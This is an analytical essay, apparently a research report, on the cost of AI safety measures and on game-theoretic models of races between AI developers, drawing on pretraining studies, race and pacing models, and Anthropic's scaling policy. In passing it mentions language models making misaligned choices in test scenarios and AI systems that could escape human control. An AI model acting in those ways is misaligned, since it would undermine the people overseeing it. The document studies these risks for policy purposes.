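Other work from Anthropic points to similar savings. Using a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to running costs. The best method that reuses the internal calculations of a Sonnet-style model adds only as much compute as one layer of the model.

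The usual drawback of safety methods that change the model itself is lost capability. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They then gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. Before any further training, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on questions related to the synthetic documents, and from 40% to 6% on questions without related documents.

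After all the models had gone through the same later training, those that had seen the synthetic documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven capability tests. The timing of the documents gave a choice between cheaper and more effective protection:

| Synthetic documents | Misaligned choices after later training | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 13.2% | 45% |
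| Only in a short final stage | 15.2% | 47% |

The model without the documents had an average capability score of 49%, but the documents' effect varied widely between tests. With the documents present throughout training, the score on one science test fell from 85% to 74%, while the score for following instructions didn't change. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to see how much scores vary by chance, so part of the apparent drop in capability may be noise. Their models are also much less capable than frontier models, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world.

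Researchers have looked for the same kind of performance loss in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that safety training can weaken these models' reasoning, and that reasoning training can badly damage their safety. It also describes ways to reduce the loss, such as training on better examples of safe reasoning or, during safety training, freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

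The size of the tax depends partly on its definition. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the general test score before safety training minus the score after, so a method that raises the score has a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only a drop in reasoning performance. The tax is therefore zero whether performance stays the same or rises, and a list of such taxes can't show which methods enhance performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that safety always reduces usefulness.

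These measurements show that some protections are already cheap, but they don't provide an estimate of θ. We can't infer from a 1% cost on one model what equally strong protection would cost on a model ten times as capable. To find out, researchers would have to measure the cost of the same level of protection across increasingly capable models. Tice and colleagues list the effect of scale as an open question, since the largest commercial models are orders of magnitude bigger than theirs.

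## The lead a frontrunner needs to afford caution

A developer that is far enough ahead can spend time on safety and still finish first. The lead it needs depends partly on how much safety work slows it down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this kind of race that several later papers extend.

### From a lead to a level of safety

Each team in the model has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of catastrophe, because no other team runs a system.

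A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. Enmity, e, measures how bad it is for a team to lose to a rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, at e = 0.4 losing is 40% as bad as a catastrophe, and at e = 1 it is equally bad.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. Their safety levels follow from two conditions:

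- If the laggard lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × the leader's safety. If it cuts its own safety just enough to win, it can expect roughly its own safety level. It therefore keeps cutting until its safety is down to (1 − e) × the leader's.
- The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still finishing just ahead. Its extra capability of Δ lets it have Δ more safety than the laggard.

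Putting these together, the leader's safety equals (1 − e) times itself plus Δ, which gives

leader's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.2. The laggard has no reason to cut safety further, since overtaking would give it a payoff of 0.2, the same as losing (0.4 × 0.5). With an enmity of 1, the laggard drops all its precautions and the leader's safety falls to 0.3.

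A losing team's safety has no effect on its own payoff, so the laggard could also choose a lower level of safety than this. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race, which leaves only one equilibrium. That equilibrium approaches the result above as luck disappears.

### What a lower tax does to the risk

Full safety always costs one unit of score in the original model. To see the effect of cheaper safety, we can add a tax t and make the score c − t × s. The leader's extra capability then pays for Δ/t of extra safety, and the result becomes

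leader's safety = Δ/(t × e), or 1 if Δ is larger than t × e

The lead needed for full safety is therefore the tax t times the enmity e, so halving the tax halves the required lead. A leader that is 0.5 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 1 has a 50% risk of catastrophe at t = 1 and no risk at t = 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over many possible races, with every capability between 0 and some maximum equally likely. Take two teams, a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1. If L is the lead needed for full safety, the leader has such a lead with probability (1 − L/2)², and the average risk is

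L/2 − L²/12

This is a special case of their general formula, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates in the same form.

| Tax t | Lead needed for full safety | Chance that the leader has it | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 77% | 12% |

The percentages depend heavily on the maximum capability, which no one has really measured. Bova and colleagues interpret it as how hard the AI is to build compared with how hard it is to make fully safe. If the maximum were 10 instead of 2, the average risk at t = 1 would be about 10%, because most leads would be large compared with the tax. Halving the tax has the same effect on risk as doubling the maximum.

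The number of teams also matters. With five teams, the gap between the best two is usually smaller, and the average risk is 67% at t = 1 and 45% at t = 0.5. So five teams with cheap safety are slightly more dangerous than two teams with expensive safety.

The lead needed is t × e, so lowering enmity reduces it just as well as lowering the tax. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. This makes losing less painful, because some of the winner's profits go to causes the loser also values. If the winner donates half and the teams see a donation as 40% as bad as a catastrophe, an enmity of 1 effectively falls to 0.625. The average risk in the two-team example then drops from 42% to 28%, and to 15% if the tax is also halved.

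### Why the leader offsets nothing

Rivals in this race use none of a safety gain to raise performance, whereas in the earlier contests they used some or all of it. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5, the laggard has 1.1, and enmity is 1. The laggard takes no precautions and scores 1.1. The leader can trade 0.4 of its capability for safety and still match that score, so at t = 1 its risk is 60%. At t = 0.5 it trades the same 0.4 for twice as much safety, and its risk falls to 20%. The leader scores 1.1 in both cases, so the offset rate is zero.

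The leader wants only to win, and it is certain to win once it scores just above the laggard's best possible score, so it gains nothing by performing better than that. Cheaper safety doesn't raise the laggard's best score, because the laggard achieves that score by taking no precautions and so saves nothing when precautions become cheaper.

In the ratio and logit contests, by contrast, extra performance always improved a developer's odds. Adding luck to this race wouldn't be enough alone to bring the offset back. In the logit contest of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with m = 5, an enmity of 1 and equal teams, each team still gives up 0.4 of its capability when t drops from 1 to 0.5, so the risk again falls from 60% to 20%.

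This happens because the chance of success is proportional to the performance given up, divided by the tax t. Halving the tax doubles that chance at every score, up to full safety, so no score becomes more attractive relative to the others. In Trammell's formula, however, better technology helps most at high performance, which gives developers a reason to raise performance. If a frontrunner earned more from a more capable system and faced a formula like Trammell's, it would use part of a safety gain for performance even with a comfortable lead.

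So the zero is less general than it looks. It fits a leader that is racing to a fixed goal with techniques that don't benefit developers who skip them, but it fits less well when the leader keeps selling better products after it is ahead.

### Laggards that can still win

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is behind can win only by outscoring the leader, so it gives up if the lead is large enough. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the laggard can succeed first with inferior technology. Each of two states moves up one level of knowledge with a fixed probability per period. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology that its knowledge allows, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The weaker version is less likely to win the race but also less likely to cause a disaster. At the third and highest level of knowledge,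 the technology is safe and certain to work.

When the leader is at the second level and the laggard is at the first, the laggard has no weaker version to fall back on, so it must take the full risk or wait. It waits unless it minds losing a lot and its inferior technology would often work, in which case it deploys before it has learned how to do so safely.

A lead can therefore make the race more dangerous. Catching up lowers the risk when it lets a frustrated laggard get the same performance from a version it understands better, but raises the risk when it brings in a laggard that would otherwise have stayed out of the race. The leader may also respond to a gambling laggard by deploying sooner, because winning removes the danger that the laggard will cause a disaster.

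Stafford and colleagues find that when rivals aren't yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer. For one example, they plot how the overall risk varies with the danger of the most powerful version, with enmity at 0.3, a 5% chance that the weaker version causes a disaster, and a 25% chance per period that each state advances. The percentages in the last column below are calculated from their rules with the same settings.

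| Chance of disaster from the most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version, and both use the most powerful one if they draw level | 9% |
| 15% | Both use the most powerful version they have at once | 16% |
| 6% | The same | 6% |

Cutting the dangerous version's risk from 25% to 15% quadruples the overall risk. Nobody was using that version at 25%, so making it safer would have brought no benefit even if behaviour had stayed fixed. Once both states deploy at once, further improvements lower the overall risk, but even when the version's risk is 6%, the overall risk is still higher than it was at 25%.

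As in the fixed-prize contest, higher enmity makes the race more dangerous but also makes safety research more likely to help. Bitter rivals deploy risky technology anyway, so safety research does less to weaken their restraint.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that scientists should sometimes perhaps wait to share safety research on powerful weapons until it substantially reduces the risk. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back from using for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial advance could persuade governments that such weapons are safe enough to use even though much of the danger remains.

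They also suggest making less powerful versions safer, so that states choose those instead. The example above partly supports this. When the most powerful version has an 18% chance of disaster, halving the weaker version's risk makes it the better choice for states that are level, and the overall risk falls from 9% to 4%. But when that chance is 25%, the same improvement brings no gain, because the leader starts using the weaker version earlier.

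Knowledge in the model comes in only three steps, which helps produce the sudden jumps in the table. When there are several equilibria, the results describe the least dangerous one, but states in a real race may fail to coordinate on it.

### Whether cheap safety helps the laggard catch up

The case for cheaper safety rests on the assumption that the lead stays the same when the safety tax falls. The lead may change if a safety technique also gives developers useful knowledge about building AI, or if publishing it helps the weaker team more than the frontrunner.

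The leader's safety depends on Δ/t, the lead divided by the tax, so it improves only if the tax falls by a larger proportion than the lead. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a safety of 0.6 at t = 1. If a published technique halves the tax and leaves the lead at 0.6, the leader can reach full safety. If the technique also cuts the lead to 0.3, safety stays at 0.6, and if it cuts the lead to 0.2, safety falls to 0.4.

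Cheaper safety can also help the laggard even if it learns nothing about capability. A laggard with an enmity below 1 still takes some precautions, so cheaper safety makes it a faster competitor. In one example, the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5, and both teams start from t = 1.

| Whose tax is halved | Leader's safety |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.40 |
| Only the laggard's | 0.27 |
| Both teams' | 0.80 |
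| Only the leader's | 1.00 |

A leader that shares its technique is safer than it was before the discovery, but less safe than if it had kept the technique to itself. At an enmity of 1, sharing makes no difference, because the laggard wouldn't use the technique. In these figures, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If the loser's system can too, the case for sharing is stronger.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both teams choose less safety when the loser's safety counts as well as the winner's, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If the two count equally, enmity is 1, and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, each team chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's counted, unless it would then have had more than enough incentive to choose full safety.

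Helping one developer directly is another way to change the lead. A large enough subsidy can make its recipient safer, as in the model of Jensen and colleagues, but here it has to go to the leader. With an enmity of 1 and a tax of 1, adding 0.3 to the capability of a leader that is 0.3 ahead raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.6. Giving the laggard the same help brings the teams level, which reduces safety to zero. This isn't a general rule, because Stafford and colleagues show that helping a frustrated laggard can calm the race. They think it may be better to reduce enmity or to persuade both sides not to deploy.

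### What rivals know about each other

A developer can use its lead for safety only if it knows it has one. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know every team's capability, only their own, or not even their own. The average risks below are for the same two teams, with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | Risk at t = 1 | Risk at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 23% |
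| Only its own capability | 33% | 8% |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |

Teams that know each other's capabilities take risks whenever they are close in capability. If each team knows only its own capability, it takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is a risk-taker only if both teams are weak, which is rarer. A lower safety tax makes a weak team less desperate, so it helps much more when capabilities are private. Halving the tax then cuts the risk to a quarter of its previous level, compared with a little over half when capabilities are public.

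Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information tends to increase the danger, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the effect also depends on luck. In one set of their simulations, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when the decisiveness m is above about 6, and safer below that. Luck plays a larger part at lower m, so close rivals gain less by cutting corners, and teams that can see they are far apart needn't compete so hard. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as teams that know only their own.

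Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to show how mistaken beliefs can start a race. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leadership exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States quickly built its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and assembled six weapons by 1990 without drawing its rivals into a race.

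These cases are better evidence about speed than about safety. They show countries building faster when they thought they were behind, but building more missiles doesn't mean taking fewer precautions with each one. Countries also had many other reasons for what they did, and the theory's proponents chose the cases to illustrate it.

### A pause that depends on a lead

The AI developer Anthropic has written a lead condition into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this approach and added an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

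Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, still includes the lead condition. The condition is met if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. If the condition is met, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will postpone developing and deploying AI until it has one. This commitment ends once the company no longer believes its lead is significant.

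Anthropic's reasoning is close to that of the race model. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

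Safety techniques that take less time would make the new commitment more useful, because Anthropic could more easily finish the work within the usable part of its lead. Suppose that Anthropic is five months ahead, counts any lead under two months as insignificant, and needs six months to make a strong case for safety. The commitment would lapse after a delay of three months, with the work half done. If better techniques cut the work to three months, Anthropic could finish it while the commitment still applied.

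The policy doesn't quantify a "significant" lead, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has one. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition applies. If it overestimates its rivals, it could end a delay too early, much as the US Air Force's estimate encouraged a missile build-up against a rival that was behind.

Losing the lead doesn't oblige the company to resume. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and version 3.4 added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even in cases the commitments don't cover. But the company would still decide at the time, and if the race model is right, the pressure against pausing will be strongest when a rival is close behind.

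## When safety knowledge grows during the race

In most of the models so far, safety technology improves once and developers then adjust. If it keeps improving while they compete, they have another reason to hold back, because a system that is too dangerous now may be safe to build later. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for this. The signatories wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

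In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention. They find that firms are more likely to hold back if researchers quickly raise the level of capability that can be made safe, but more likely to race if researchers make it less dangerous to exceed that level. These results come from the version of 24 September 2026. MIT's *Working Papers* page lists a later version from October, so some details may have changed.

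### Two firms and a moving threshold

Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1, which they can change at any moment. A safety threshold marks the highest capability that current safety methods can handle. It rises at a constant rate g, which is below 1, so a firm at full speed eventually overtakes it.

Risk depends only on the more capable firm. There is no danger while that firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can occur at hazard rate h and would permanently end both firms' profits. Even if the firm stops development, the danger remains until the threshold rises to its level.

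A firm's profit is

e^(a × own capability − b × rival's capability)

where a is larger than b and both are positive. A firm's own progress therefore raises its profit at the rate a, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate b. Because a is larger, both firms gain if they advance together.

Racing means developing at full speed all the time, while pacing means that the firms advance together along the threshold at speed g. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and a firm that is ahead may pause to let its rival or the threshold catch up.

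Take a = 2, b = 1, a discount rate r of 3 and g = 0.5, with both firms level at the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with no risk. If they race, their profits grow at a rate of 1, but they face the hazard h. Measured in units of its starting profit rate, each firm's expected future profit is worth

- 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 0.4 if they pace
- 1 ÷ (3 − 1 + h) if they race.

With r = 3, a profit one unit of time from now is worth only 5% of the same profit today, so the unit isn't a year. For a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year, one unit would be 30 years, and a hazard of 0.4 per unit would be about 1.3% a year.

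### The two cutoffs

Firms that race instead of pacing advance faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b). If the hazard is below this figure, racing is worth more than pacing to both firms. Pacing then can't last, because a firm that starts racing alone faces no more danger than if both raced, and earns at least as much.

If the rival will race whatever happens, a leader that slows to the threshold's speed gives up (1 − g)a of profit growth, because its own progress slows but its rival's doesn't. In return, it avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. Slowing down is worth it if the hazard is above (1 − g)a.

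These two figures are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem. The theorem covers Markov equilibria, in which a firm's speed depends only on the firms' current capabilities and the current threshold.

- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium, and no Markov equilibrium has the firms pacing forever from a tie at the threshold.
- If h is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
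- If h is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

With g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Safety speed g | Hazard h | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibrium | Risk per unit of time if they race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | Either | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Racing | 33% |
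| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.476 | 0.417 | Pacing | 33% |

At a hazard of 0.8, both firms would rather pace, but they can get stuck racing because neither gains by slowing down alone. An agreement to pace could help them. At 0.4, both prefer to race, so they would have no reason to sign one, even though everyone else might want them to.

Threats don't help at a hazard of 0.4 either. Each firm could promise to pace for as long as the other does and to race forever if it doesn't. But Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent pacing would still have to be worth at least as much to the firms as racing, so the lower cutoff stays the same. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough (r above 4.6 at this hazard), every equilibrium from a tie at the threshold is permanent racing, even when strategies can depend on past behaviour.

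Cooperation between firms can also be dangerous. When firms are patient (for example, r = 1.2 with h = 0.6), there is an equilibrium in which they take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid.

### Faster progress against lower hazard

Suppose the firms are pacing at g = 0.5 and h = 1.2, with no risk. A new technique then makes systems above the threshold a third as dangerous, so h falls to 0.4. Pacing is no longer an equilibrium. If the firms race, the risk of catastrophe rises from zero to 33% per unit of time, and since they never stop, catastrophe is eventually certain. Each firm's expected profit rises by about 4%.

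If the firms had already been racing at a hazard of 0.8, cutting the hazard to 0.4 would have lowered their risk from 55% to 33% per unit of time, an offset rate of zero. So a technique of this kind is most likely to backfire when firms are holding back, and whether developers show such "meaningful restraint" is debated.

If h stays at 0.4 and g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, firms that pace can advance almost as fast as firms that race, so racing adds only 0.1 to profit growth. The cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, both below the hazard, so pacing is an equilibrium again. Pacing becomes an equilibrium once g reaches 0.6, and permanent racing stops being one once g passes 0.8.

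Many real advances would probably both lower h and raise g. With a constant hazard, pacing is possible only if h ÷ (1 − g) is at least a − b. A technique that halves h therefore leaves the prospects for pacing unchanged only if it also halves 1 − g, for example by raising g from 0.5 to 0.75.

Fudenberg and Koh give alignment research and institutional preparedness as examples of what the threshold could represent. Raising the threshold resembles Trammell's idea of a safety technique that works only up to a certain level of capability. Better ways to contain a system that has gone wrong might lower the hazard instead.

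A one-time rise in the threshold, with no change in g, is less useful to firms already set on racing. At g = 0.5, raising the threshold by 0.1 gives them 0.2 more units of safe time, after which the danger is the same as before. But it can lead firms to pause when they would otherwise be too far above the threshold to do so. At h = 1.2, tied firms that follow the pacing strategy pause only if they are less than about 0.09 above the threshold. If they are 0.15 above it, they race forever, because the wait would be too long and too dangerous. If researchers raise the threshold by 0.1, the firms pause for 0.1 units of time, with an 11% risk of catastrophe, and then pace safely.

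Lower hazard can backfire even without a moving threshold. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each decide when to stop developing for good. Danger comes only from development and ends once both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the frontier ends up between the point where a monopolist would stop and the point where a firm would stop if it assumed its rival would make no further progress.

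Suppose a firm's profit is (1 + own capability)² ÷ (1 + rival's capability). The two stopping points are then the same, and the firms stop when 2 ÷ (1 + capability) falls to the hazard rate.

| Hazard rate | Capability when they stop | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 78% |
| 0.25, same behaviour | 3 | 53% |
| 0.25, after adjustment | 7 | 83% |

The offset rate is 1.2, and rivalry has nothing to do with it, because a monopolist would stop at the same points.

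### When danger rises gradually

In the worked example of pacing, being slightly above the threshold was as dangerous as being far above it. This assumption fits a danger that appears once a system can escape human control. If each extra capability makes an accident slightly more likely, a hazard that rises gradually from zero is more realistic.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider a linear hazard, equal to a slope times the distance above the threshold. They replace h in the theorem with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. Faster safety progress still favours pacing, but it can no longer always eliminate racing. When g is close to 1, racing firms gain little over pacing firms, but they also move away from the threshold very slowly and so face little danger.

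The figures below apply their formulas to a = 2, b = 1 and r = 3.

| Safety speed g | Pacing is an equilibrium if the slope is at least | Racing is an equilibrium if the slope is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Approaching 1 | 2 | 4 |

With a slope of 3, both equilibria exist in every row, so firms that expect each other to race may keep racing no matter how fast safety improves. Faster progress still makes their race less dangerous. The risk over the first unit of time after they leave the threshold is 53% at g = 0.5 and 14% at g = 0.9.

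When the hazard rises gradually, firms that care more about the distant future are more inclined to pace, because they give more weight to the high hazards late in a race. With a constant hazard, the discount rate does not affect the two cutoffs.

### When a leader waits

Rivals are rarely level. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it has caught up, and the leader decides whether to let it.

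Suppose the leader is exactly at the threshold, with g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.8. While its rival races, the leader does worse by holding back than by racing, and it holds back only because both firms will pace once they are level. The bigger its lead, the longer that takes. With these numbers, it holds back if its lead is at most about 0.17, where its profit is about 67% higher than its rival's. If its lead is larger, it races forever. At a hazard of 1.2, it holds back however large its lead, because pacing is better than racing even if the rival never slows down.

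By contrast, a larger lead makes the leader safer in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. In the model discussed here, every bit of lead brings in profit, so the leader loses money by giving any of it up.

A leader above the threshold may pause until safety catches up, and then advance along the threshold. If safety is too far behind, the leader races instead, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to the danger for a long time. With a constant hazard, the leader pauses immediately or not at all, but with a linear hazard it may race a little further first, since a small extra distance adds only a little danger.

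The leader's choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a linear hazard, g = 0.5 and a leader that is 0.1 ahead at the threshold. The leader does best to hold back if the rival will pace once the two are level. But if the rival will keep racing, holding back until the rival catches up gives the leader 0.3396 per unit of starting profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. A leader unsure which kind of rival it faces therefore risks about 1.5% of its value by holding back.

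A public commitment to caution might help, but models differ on how rivals would respond. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, as described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that credibly commits to caution causes its competitors to slow down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a follower doesn't slow down until it has caught up with the leader.

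### Models that rivals cannot see

Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay as a fixed lag before a model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival. A firm that secretly stops pacing can then build a lead of (1 − g) × the lag before its rival notices.

Hidden models make no difference when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, because pacing is impossible even without them. They also make no difference when the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, because pacing survives any lag. When the hazard stays between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. At g = 0.5, the longest workable lag is 0.35 units of time for a constant hazard of 0.8, but only 0.09 if a safety technique cuts the hazard to 0.6. A lower hazard can therefore make pacing more fragile even when pacing is still possible.

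Secrecy is a bigger problem when profit depends mostly on being ahead. If one unit is 30 years, the lag of 0.35 is about ten years, which would make secrecy seem a minor problem. With a = 11 and b = 10, the firms gain just as much from advancing together as before, and the lower cutoff is still 0.5, but at a hazard of 0.8 the longest workable lag falls to about 0.023 units, or eight months.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest an outside evaluator embedded in the company, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

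*Racing to Ruin* gives a reason for caution about this advice. When stopping is permanent, faster detection has what Fudenberg and Koh call a "double-edged" effect. A firm that stops can expect its rival to find out and follow sooner, but each firm is also more tempted to keep going until it is sure its rival has stopped. If firms are moderately confident that their rival is rational, better monitoring can first eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, and restore it only when detection becomes fast enough. The problem is less severe if firms can resume development at any time, as in the pacing model, because stopping first is then easier to reverse.

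### Where safety progress comes from

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at rate g whatever the firms do. The model therefore omits crowding out, since neither firm has safety research to cut back. It also omits the possibility that safety research needs access to the newest systems, in which case pacing would slow progress in safety as well as capability.

Suppose the threshold rises at a rate of 0.5 while the firms race but 0.3 while they pace. Pacing is then worth 1 ÷ 2.7, or 0.370, instead of 0.4. The lowest constant hazard at which firms would agree to pace rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

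In Gan's model, labs produce safety knowledge themselves, using computing power that they could otherwise use for customers or capability research. A lab that pauses capability research can continue its safety research, so waiting still improves safety. But this knowledge only reduces the danger by a proportion and never removes it, so a slower lab is also exposed to the danger for longer. Gan shows that delay adds risk if the danger comes only from having a system in use, is the same at every capability level, and falls only as time passes.

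For example, suppose the danger starts at 1% a month, halves every 20 months as safety knowledge grows, and ends when development is complete. A lab that takes 10 months runs a total risk of 8.1%, and one that takes 20 months runs 13.4%. Slowing down is more attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because there the threshold eventually catches up and the danger disappears.

The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range depends on such rewards and punishments.

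### More firms and costlier development

With more than two firms, one reckless firm can undo the restraint of all the others, because the most capable system determines the danger. A cautious leader facing a rival that races regardless would hold back only if the hazard were above the upper cutoff. At g = 0.5 and h = 0.8, two firms can pace together, but not if a third is certain to race past them.

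In *Racing to Ruin*, the upper limit on how far development goes holds for any number of rational firms, provided that each sees immediately when another stops, because a firm that stops can then expect the rest to follow. With more firms, it is harder to be sure that every firm is rational and that the others can see when it stops. Adding firms can also raise the risk even when all of them are rational, as in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*.

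Fudenberg and Koh's firms also pay nothing for development, which makes racing look more attractive than it would be if speed were expensive. At a hazard of 0.4, racing is worth only 4% more than pacing, so if racing used up more than 4% of a firm's profit, both firms would prefer to pace. But firms with limited resources may speed up by cutting safety work, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Costly development would then make racing less appealing but make any race that did happen more dangerous.

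A disaster costs these firms only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also counted losses to others would be easier to keep at a safe pace, and that permanent racing would be the only outcome in fewer cases. Racing at a hazard of 0.4 gains the firms only 4%, so making them responsible for even a limited part of those losses might lead them not to race.

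## How large the offset is in a calibrated race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Texas A&M economist Li Gan, calibrates a model of a race between AI labs. When safety research becomes more productive in the model, the labs speed up, which offsets between 26% and 34% of the expected gain. This figure depends on a chain of assumptions, some of which could change its sign.

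### Three labs and one finish line

The labs race through Gan's takeoff period, from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

A lab that halves the share of its compute spent on research from 50% to 25% finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only 4.1 months because compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and because a lab needs four times the research compute to work twice as fast.

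Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later system. A year of this research at the 5% share cuts all later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab is therefore better prepared at each level of capability, but it is exposed to danger for longer.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a business of fixed value, and one lab also wins a prize. The prize makes up half of the industry's total value. A logit contest over arrival dates decides who wins it. With the sensitivity Gan uses, a lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are tied.

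### The value of a month

Gan defines the value of a month as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard, so a value of 1% is a reduction of 0.01. When labs put 50% of their compute into research, the extra knowledge gained in a month adds 10.8% to this value and the extra exposure subtracts 2.6%, leaving about 8.3% after rounding. The value is lower for slower labs because they have already removed much of the danger.

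A lab speeds up for as long as the value of a month is below a certain level, which Gan calls its hurdle. To see where the hurdle comes from, suppose that one of three level labs finishes a month earlier:

- It receives its payoff a month sooner, which is worth 0.25% at a discount rate of 3% a year.
- Its odds of winning the prize improve, which is worth another 2.5% of its payoff.
- Its own systems cause only a third of the industry's hazard, so it counts only a third of the value of a month as a cost.

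The lab stops speeding up when a third of the value of a month equals 2.75%, so its hurdle is 8.25%. Gan rounds this to 8.3%.

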